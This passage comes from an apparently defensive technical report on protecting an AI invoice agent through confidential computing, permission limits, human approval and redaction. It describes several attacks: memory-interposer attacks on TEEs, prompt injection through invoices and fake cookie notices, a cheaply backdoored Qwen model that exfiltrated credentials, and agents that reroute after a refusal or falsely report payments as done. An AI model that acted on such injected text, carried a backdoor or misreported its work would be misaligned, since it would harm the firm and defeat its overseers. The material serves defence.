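Companies apply the idea in different ways. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for its devices. Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, does a similar job for Google's features. Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted, in beta as of October 2026, rents customers a dedicated server.

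| | Apple | Google | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders inspect the code? | Published programs, with source code for some parts | Only hashes of the programs; hired auditors saw more | Open source, except some firmware |
| Can any agent use it? | Designed for Apple Intelligence features | Designed for Google's own features | Yes, through an API, for customers in the beta |
| Models | Apple's, built with Gemini technology | Gemini | Some of Cohere's, plus Gemma, GPT-OSS, Phi, Qwen, Ministral and Devstral |

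Apple gives outsiders the most means of checking its service, Private Cloud Compute. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes tools that let researchers run a copy of the server software on a Mac, modify it, and check the public log of releases. The service originally ran only on Apple's own chips, but in 2026 Apple extended it to Intel and NVIDIA processors in Google's data centres. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises researchers the same access there, though it planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview.

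Google's system required more trust in its provider, at least at launch. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the servers check one another against internal reference values, and that a server that passes receives a secret key from Google. The user's device then checks for proof that the server holds this key. An outsider can compare the hashes of the programs with a public list, but a hash doesn't reveal what a program does. The security company NCC Group audited the design, and Google planned to let outside experts examine the attestation evidence later. The system's first uses were suggestions and summaries of recordings on Pixel phones, according to TechInformed.

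Both companies also try to prevent anyone from singling out one user. Google separates the user's identity from the request and sends the request through other companies' relays to hide the user's network address. This helps keep an agent's actions correct as well as its data secret, because an insider who wants to change one firm's payment must first find that firm's traffic. Cohere, by contrast, gives each customer a separate server, so the host knows which machine to attack.

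The invoice agent's owner could realistically use only Cohere's service. A small program verifies the server before forwarding the agent's requests, and the API accepts OpenAI's format, which many runtimes use. Cohere's *Supported Models* states that every model runs on a single NVIDIA H100 with 80 GB of memory, which rules out the largest open models. Customers pay for the processor by the hour, so if the agent handles only a few invoices a day, its owner would pay mostly for idle time.

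### Attacks with a soldering iron

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly defeated these protections with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module. KU Leuven announced one such attack, Battering RAM, that year. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, disclosed in October 2025, that works on newer servers with DDR5 memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a cheaper device in September 2026.

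| Attack | Access needed | Result | Chip makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | The motherboard of an older DDR4 server, and a device costing under €50 | Extracts protected data | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail | A DDR5 server, and under $1,000 of second-hand equipment | Steals Intel attestation keys; extracts signing keys from AMD-protected machines | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| DDRop | A few minutes at a DDR5 server, a $159 device, and control of the host software | Forges Intel reports and reads protected memory | Intel and AMD received advance notice |

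TEE.fail exploits these servers' deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted. The researchers watched encrypted values travel to and from memory and matched them to steps in a known calculation. They recovered an Intel attestation key after observing a single signature, then signed reports for machines with no protection. They ran an interface for a language model this way and passed NVIDIA's check by presenting a report from a different computer.

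DDRop makes the memory module ignore selected writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. The researchers used this to start their own virtual machine, which could contain any backdoor, and replace its measurement with that of legitimate software. Intel's processor then signed the false measurement. An optional stronger setting protects other customers' machines from some of the attack, but it doesn't prevent this forgery.

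Intel, in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), both state that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks. AMD still released updates for another physical attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. But Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change its memory encryption on existing processors through an update.

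A user therefore still has to trust whoever controls physical access to the server. That may be reasonable for a large cloud company's data centre, but not for a stranger's server rented through an online marketplace. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that the attacker could also be a technician, someone who tampers with equipment in transit, or a government that compels access. Cohere's security page warns about physical attacks, but its examples, power analysis and chip probing, sound harder than plugging in a $159 board.

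The stolen key is the most troubling result because the thief can use it on a machine other than the one they opened. A valid signature from Intel then no longer proves that the user's data is going to a protected server. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a processor is in a known, secure location, or accepting only listed processors. Apple keeps a permanent record, protected by public-key cryptography, of the Google hardware in its service and requires evidence from two independent vendors for sensitive components, so one stolen key should not be enough.

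### Attacks from the host's own software

A dishonest host may be able to recover users' prompts without physically opening the server. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) did this on Intel-protected machines using only software on the host.

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer looks up each word or piece of a word in a table. The host cannot read the table, but it can temporarily block parts of the machine's memory and see which ones the tokenizer tries to use. It can narrow down the location by checking which data is in the processor's cache. Different words lead to different places in memory, so the sequence of places reveals the text. *OTRO* (2026), which studies a defence, cites reconstructions more than 90% similar to the original prompts. Protecting the graphics processor doesn't prevent the attack, because the tokenizer runs on the main processor.

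This would expose the mail and the text of the invoices that the agent sends. It probably wouldn't expose a bank balance shown in a screenshot of the firm's account, because images don't go through the text tokenizer.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) recommends fixing the problem in the software inside the protected machine. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer whose lookups follow the same pattern whatever the text, and found the added delay acceptable. They told Apple, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others about the problem in November 2025. A customer can ask whether a service has adopted such a tokenizer, but nobody can patch the memory encryption that TEE.fail exploits.

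AMD's protections have had more fundamental failures. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack in which a malicious host redirects memory traffic while the server starts up. The host can then read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time in the researchers' tests. *Mior* (September 2026) describes a related attack with similar results, which sends the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The security processor's checks pass even though the protections were never set up. *SKYFALL* recovers protected data left in AMD's processor cache.

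Given these attacks, confidential computing seems more like a strong extra barrier than a substitute for a trustworthy host. It stops an employee who has only administrator access from reading prompts in memory, and it keeps readable prompts off the host's disks, where a thief or a court could obtain them. It seems much weaker against a host with skilled engineers and a reason to target a particular customer.

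### Proving which model answered

A customer may also want proof that an answer came from the advertised model. For that, the signature has to be tied to that model's weights. A signature that only exposes tampering by a router isn't enough, because a provider can also sign a cheaper model's answer.

Attested hardware can link each answer to a specific model file. The protected software computes a hash of the weights when it loads them, includes the hash in its signed report, and signs each answer with a key tied to that report. The customer can then check that every tool call came from the same model file. This works for closed models too, because the provider can publish the hash while keeping the weights secret. An API customer would get close to the same assurance as a local owner that the model hasn't changed.

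*PAL*M* (2026) uses Intel and NVIDIA hardware to produce signed evidence about operations on large models. It assumes that the processors work as designed and excludes attacks on the memory connection, so a host with a key stolen through TEE.fail could forge the evidence.

Signing a short message takes a small fraction of a millisecond. Running the model in protected mode adds more overhead. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured this overhead on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 processors.

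| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One processor, tuned software | Under 1% |
| 229-billion-parameter model on four processors | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight processors | About 3% |
| One processor, standard software in an inefficient mode | 35% to 39% |

The calculations run at almost full speed. The delay comes from encrypting the commands and data that pass between processors. Each command to the graphics processor takes about 12 microseconds longer, and badly configured software sends hundreds of commands for every token. Bundling the commands removes most of the delay.

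Asad and Grunseid work for a company that specialises in confidential computing, but their test was fair because it compared the same machine with protection on and off. They did not measure how long attestation or starting the protected machine takes. They found more overhead for long inputs with short outputs. The invoice agent closely fits that pattern, since it sends a long history and gets back a few clicks. Caching the history should reduce the overhead.

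Recomputation can check whether a provider ran the model it claims to, without trusting special hardware. Someone with the same weights runs the request again and checks whether the answer is consistent with that model's output. The checker already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens in one pass, which is faster than generating them one at a time. It has to allow for small rounding differences between chips, and it needs the provider's random sampling choices or a way to account for them.

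Checking a random sample keeps the cost down. If the provider uses the wrong model for a share s of its answers and the customer rechecks a share r, the chance of catching at least one substitution in n answers is

1 − (1 − rs)ⁿ

If each of 1,000 answers has a 10% chance of being substituted and a 5% chance of being rechecked, independently, the agent has about a 99.3% chance of catching at least one substitution, assuming the check always recognises one. Rechecking adds at most about 5% to the computing. But if the provider changes only one answer, to redirect one payment, there is only a 5% chance that the agent rechecks it. To prevent that theft, the agent would have to recheck every consequential answer before acting on it.

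Recomputation also requires access to the weights and somewhere to run them. A firm with the hardware for this could often run the model itself. A firm could instead pay a second provider to check the output, but then two companies would see its invoices.

### Open weights on an attested server

An owner who cannot afford the hardware for a good local model can run an open-weight model on a rented, attested server. Cohere's *Encrypted Vault Overview* advertises its service as private AI without self-hosting. As on a local machine, the owner can choose a model that outsiders have examined and keep using the same version. The host supplies computing power but, if the protection holds, cannot read the owner's mail or change the agent's tool calls.

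Users of this arrangement must still trust the model's publisher, because the server will load backdoored weights and correctly report their hash. The server will also encrypt a hostile instruction in an invoice, pass it to the model and return the resulting tool call intact. As with a local model, no provider can monitor the traffic for signs of a hijacked agent.

Cohere's catalogue includes Qwen models, the family in which Cohere found the unrequested upload to Beijing. Running one in the vault would hide the firm's data from Cohere, but would not stop the model from writing the same upload command. The runtime on the firm's computer would receive that command over a verified connection and carry it out unless something else blocked it.

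## How should permissions be set when the model itself is in doubt?

No test can show that a downloaded model has no backdoor, and a provider's customers cannot inspect the model at all. But an agent's owner can limit what a bad answer can do, because a tool call is only a request until the runtime executes it. A firewall that blocks requests to unfamiliar addresses will do so whether the request came from a backdoor, a malicious router, instructions in the small print of an invoice or a mistake.

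Caimito Agile Life's *A Useful AI Model Can Still Carry a Backdoor* (2026) describes a test by the security company ProjectDiscovery, which planted a backdoor in a small Qwen model using 125 poisoned examples and less than $50 of computing. The model generated the malicious command in response to all 50 prompts that contained the trigger. When the model ran inside Codex, the attack sent dummy credentials to the researchers' server. This worked only because the agent had permission to run the command and contact that server.

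### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

An agent that reads private data but cannot send anything out cannot leak it. The risk rises sharply when the agent can send data out and also reads text written by strangers, because a stranger can then email it instructions to send the private data away. Removing the agent's access to private data, its exposure to strangers' text, or its ability to send data out prevents this attack. For example, an agent that reads mail from strangers could run without access to the user's bank account.

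That rule assumes that the model behaves well until someone else's text misleads it. A backdoored model or a malicious router can leak private data without a hostile email, as long as the agent has access to that data and a way to send it out. An owner who doubts the model should therefore treat its output as untrusted.

### Ordinary limits and their gaps

Giving the agent its own user account keeps it away from the owner's documents and saved passwords. A virtual machine separates the agent further because the machine has its own operating system. Neither protects what the owner puts inside, so an agent in a virtual machine with a logged-in bank page can still send money to a thief.

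Egress control limits where data can go. A firewall outside the agent's machine allows a short list of addresses and blocks the rest. It should also restrict name lookups, because a thief who runs a domain's name server can receive data hidden in the names being looked up. The firewall usually cannot distinguish good uses of an allowed address from bad ones, so if the list includes a file-sharing site, the agent can upload the firm's files there.

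A separate program can add credentials after the model has made its request, which keeps them out of the model's input. The model then cannot reveal a password, and the provider never receives it. Short-lived credentials help too, since a login token that expires after ten minutes is useless to someone who finds it in a month-old log. But a hostile model can still misuse the access while it lasts.

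Payment caps have to cover totals as well as single payments. With a cap of $2,000 per payment and no other limit, an agent that makes one payment a minute for eight hours can spend $960,000. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a checker against attackers who split transfers into smaller steps or tried to change the rules. The checker stopped every attack in their transfer test and took an average of 0.44 milliseconds per check. Such a checker enforces only the rules someone has written, and the owner has to keep those rules where the agent cannot edit them.

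Read-only access is a good default. When the agent does need to change something, it can prepare a draft for a person to approve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, specify a gateway that works this way and can tie a request to its exact contents with a hash:

h = H(tool, values, expected effect)

If the model changes one digit of the account number after the gateway computes the hash, the hashes no longer match and the gateway rejects the payment. An optional check also rejects it if the situation has changed since the review, for example because someone has already paid the invoice. Neither check prevents a bad payment if the person approves a bad draft.

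### How well do people review requests?

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. In one scenario, the user wanted an auditor to receive only summary totals from supplier invoices. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note made the agent copy the raw invoice rows into "report.csv", which it then asked to send to the auditor. The recipient was correct and the file name looked harmless.

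Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The values, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

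More information clearly helped. Organising it better may have helped too, but only 20 people saw each kind of prompt, so the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Even at a 24.2% approval rate, an attacker who gets five independent attempts has about a 75% chance of at least one approval. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, so the volunteers may have been more alert than a bookkeeper who sees one bad payment a year.

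Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who reviewed every action approved 40% of those seven, or 32% excluding a harmless call to an airport.

Another group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the out-of-task actions that the agent asked about. They saw fewer prompts than the first group but approved a larger share, so fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. Yan assigned some of this group non-randomly, which weakens the comparison.

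Evidence of approval fatigue also comes from outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. User review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 where the user had turned on automatic approval and 31 where the prompt did not explain what the command would do. These reports don't show how common approval fatigue is, because people rarely report sessions that go well. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness and deadlines more than trust. It also notes that agents look for another route after a refusal, so denying one command may not prevent the result.

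Some approval prompts make careful review difficult. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Desktop and Cline required users to scroll sideways to see long values in full. An attacker could put stolen credentials past the visible edge.

The owner's approval is best kept for a few important actions. For a payment, the approval prompt should show the supplier, amount and full account number, and warn the owner if the number differs from the one last used for that supplier. Software outside the model has to make that comparison, because a hostile model could describe the payment falsely.

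### What stricter designs cost

Some designs set limits on what an agent may do before it reads anything from an untrusted source. In CaMeL, one model writes a program from the user's request alone. A second model reads the emails and web pages but cannot add steps to the program. Ordinary code checks where each value came from.

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, compared several such designs on 15 open-weight models, most of them small, using the AgentDojo tasks.

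| Design | Successful attacks in 13,935 attempts | Tasks completed without an attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

In Progent, the agent's own model writes the list of permitted actions, and those lists let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. That is a good reason not to let a model in doubt write its own permissions. CapLite instead uses fixed code, which allows a payment only if the user's request states the recipient and amount, or the user confirms them.

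That rule works for "pay Smith Ltd $400" but not for "pay this month's invoices", because the recipients and amounts are in the invoices. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most defences cannot support tasks where the right action depends on what the agent reads along the way. The invoice agent's owner can partly solve this problem by approving the recipients in advance.

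CaMeL is also slow. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, *AttriGuard* (2026) measured an average of 165 seconds per task, compared with 11 for an undefended agent. But *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that rewording an attack does not defeat CaMeL's tracking of values if its rules are correct.

Results were worse for agents that run shell commands. In *INFUSE*, an adaptation of Progent reduced completed work by 64–75% on three of four models, while a control modelled on CaMeL barely changed how often attacks succeeded. *INFUSE* built its own versions of both, so the original systems might do better.

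A narrower check can disrupt legitimate work much less. Hossain and colleagues also tested a gate that tracks which data went into each file and blocks actions that break the user's instructions. Across two small models, it cut the number of hostile runs that ended in an unsafe action from 110 to 13 out of 240, while the number of legitimate runs completed fell only from 214 to 206 out of 240. But when the gate could see only part of the agent's activity, blocking every uncertain action reduced completion to 76.7%.

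Computer-use agents are harder to protect this way because they normally look at the screen before each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planning model write a full plan, with branches for likely situations, before a second model looked at the screen. The system completed 57% of the tasks that an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent could do, counting a task as complete if any of five attempts worked. It completed 28% on the first attempt, which is the more relevant figure for an agent that pays bills because a failed attempt may already have sent money.

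The attacker could still influence the choice between branches. For instance, the plan included closing cookie notices, so a fake one in an advertisement got the screen-reading model to click a link to the attacker's site.

CaMeL and Foerster's design both trust the planning model. If that model has a backdoor, or a router rewrites its plan, an attacker can choose the steps. These designs mainly protect an uncompromised planner from hostile text, so an owner who doubts the planner still needs limits enforced outside it.

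### The invoice agent with broad permissions

Suppose the invoice agent can read and send all the firm's mail, use a browser logged in to the bank, reach any website, and run commands as the owner. The table lists what a hostile output could do.

| Hostile action | Local model | Remote model |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a thief | Yes | Yes |
| Send mail, invoices or passwords to a thief | Yes | Yes, and the provider already has whatever the agent has read |
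| Use password-reset emails to enter other accounts | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the emails that would reveal the fraud | Yes | Yes |
| Change later sessions | Replace the model or its standing instructions | Redirect the agent's requests to a malicious router |

Most of the damage is the same in both columns because the permissions are the same.

### The invoice agent with narrow permissions

The owner now removes the shell, runs the agent in a virtual machine and applies four limits:

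- A separate program copies invoices from the mailbox into a folder. The agent can read that folder but cannot read other mail or send any.
- The agent can pay only accounts on a list that the owner has checked.
- Each payment is capped at $2,000, and all payments together at $10,000 a week.
- The agent's browser can reach only the bank's address.

The payee list and the caps can't be enforced by inspecting clicks and keystrokes, because nothing in them is labelled as a payment. The bank could enforce both limits on a separate login for the agent, provided the agent can't change them. If the bank doesn't offer this, the owner could replace the browser with a small payment program that accepts a supplier's name and an amount, checks both, and never gives the agent the bank login.

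A hostile output that swaps in a thief's account number now fails, whichever model produced it. But some risks remain:

- The agent can pay a listed supplier twice, pay too much or pay a false invoice, up to $10,000 a week. The firm can probably recover the money from an honest supplier, but not from one that is part of the fraud.
- A thief can write to the owner instead, claiming that a supplier has changed banks. If the owner updates the list without phoning the supplier on a known number, the agent will pay the thief within the rules.
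- The agent can put private information in a payment reference, which the recipient can read. It can also type it into any message form on the bank's site.
- The agent can leave a bill unpaid and report that it paid it. The owner has to compare its reports with the bank statement.

The last limit works better with a local model. The firewall can block every outside address except the bank's, so data has no other direct way out. With a remote model, the firewall must also leave the provider's address open, and the agent sends the invoices and bank screens there as part of its normal work. The firewall cannot separate the data the provider needs from the data it doesn't.

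An outside thief could also exploit the agent's access to the provider's address. A hostile program on the agent's machine might use the thief's API key to upload the firm's files to the thief's account at the same provider. To prevent this, the owner can route requests through a program outside the virtual machine. This program accepts only the agent's normal requests and adds the firm's key itself.

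### Redacting locally and reasoning remotely

An owner who wants to use a stronger remote model can remove private details before sending a request. As *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) explains, a local program replaces these details with placeholders such as "PERSON_1", so the provider and any logs receive only the placeholders. The program can then restore the real values in the model's answer.

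Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Redactor*, measured what a common redaction tool misses, using 1,300 artificial prompts.

| Information | Share still visible after redaction |
|---|---|
| Email addresses and phone numbers | 0% |
| Street addresses | 6.0% |
| People's names | 12.3% |
| Passwords, keys and other secrets in configuration files | 16.2% |
| Organisations' names | 25.9% |
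| Sensitive details in proprietary code | 42.8% |

Organisation names that redaction misses matter to the invoice agent because they reveal the firm's suppliers. Context can also identify someone without a name. In a test of 20 prompts with descriptions such as an executive whose spouse works for a competitor, a model classified 95% as still identifying the person or organisation after redaction, the same share as before.

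Redaction also made the answers less useful. Small judge models preferred the answer generated from the original prompt 75% to 80% of the time. Placeholders can also cause an agent to make errors. *SlotGuard* (2026) notes that a model may mistake a placeholder for a missing value or copy it into a command where it doesn't fit.

*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) instead replaces private details with realistic false ones, and reports a detection score of about 99% on a test set made for that paper. Results on more varied documents are weaker. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 200 documents. The best large models, with access to tools, averaged 0.71 on a scale where 1 is best, while the best small ones scored 0.58. The most accurate redactors are therefore mostly models that the owner would have to reach through an API, which means sending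 out the private details before they are redacted. People agreed with the benchmark on 89.4% of the details that should always be hidden, but on only 47.7% of those that depend on context.

Screenshots are harder to redact because the program must first read the text in the image. The system in *PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) still leaked 12% to 22% of private values over five screens, compared with 33% to 72% for the most similar earlier system. It had little effect on the agent's work, changing success on 138 Android tasks by between −3.6 and +2.2 percentage points compared with sending everything.

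Placeholders can also protect payments. If the remote model sees only "ACCOUNT_1", the local program fills in the real number and the provider cannot alter it. The provider could still return a thief's account number instead of the placeholder, so the program must refuse any account number that is not a placeholder. Yuan and Li leave such checks to the agent's own software.

### Keeping sensitive steps local

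Another option is to give the sensitive steps to a local model. Agyemang and colleagues used a small local model to answer simple requests, then redacted and reworded the rest before sending them to a remote provider. The local model handled 94% of the requests containing personal data but only 38% of those containing code. The whole system leaked 0.6% of the personal details and 31.3% of the sensitive details in code, counting partial leaks. Most of the privacy came from answering requests locally. Real office work is probably more complex than these artificial prompts, so more of it would go to the provider.

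Foerster and colleagues' design can also have a remote model plan from the user's request alone while a local model reads the screen. This keeps on-screen information, such as an invoice, from the provider, but the planner has to work without it too. *PlanTwin* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the remote planner receives a simplified description of the local files with the private details removed.

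The runtime also has to keep the two models' histories separate. If a local model reads the bank balance and the runtime adds it to a shared history, the next remote request will send the balance to the provider. Because either model can return a harmful tool call, the payee list and the caps have to apply to both.
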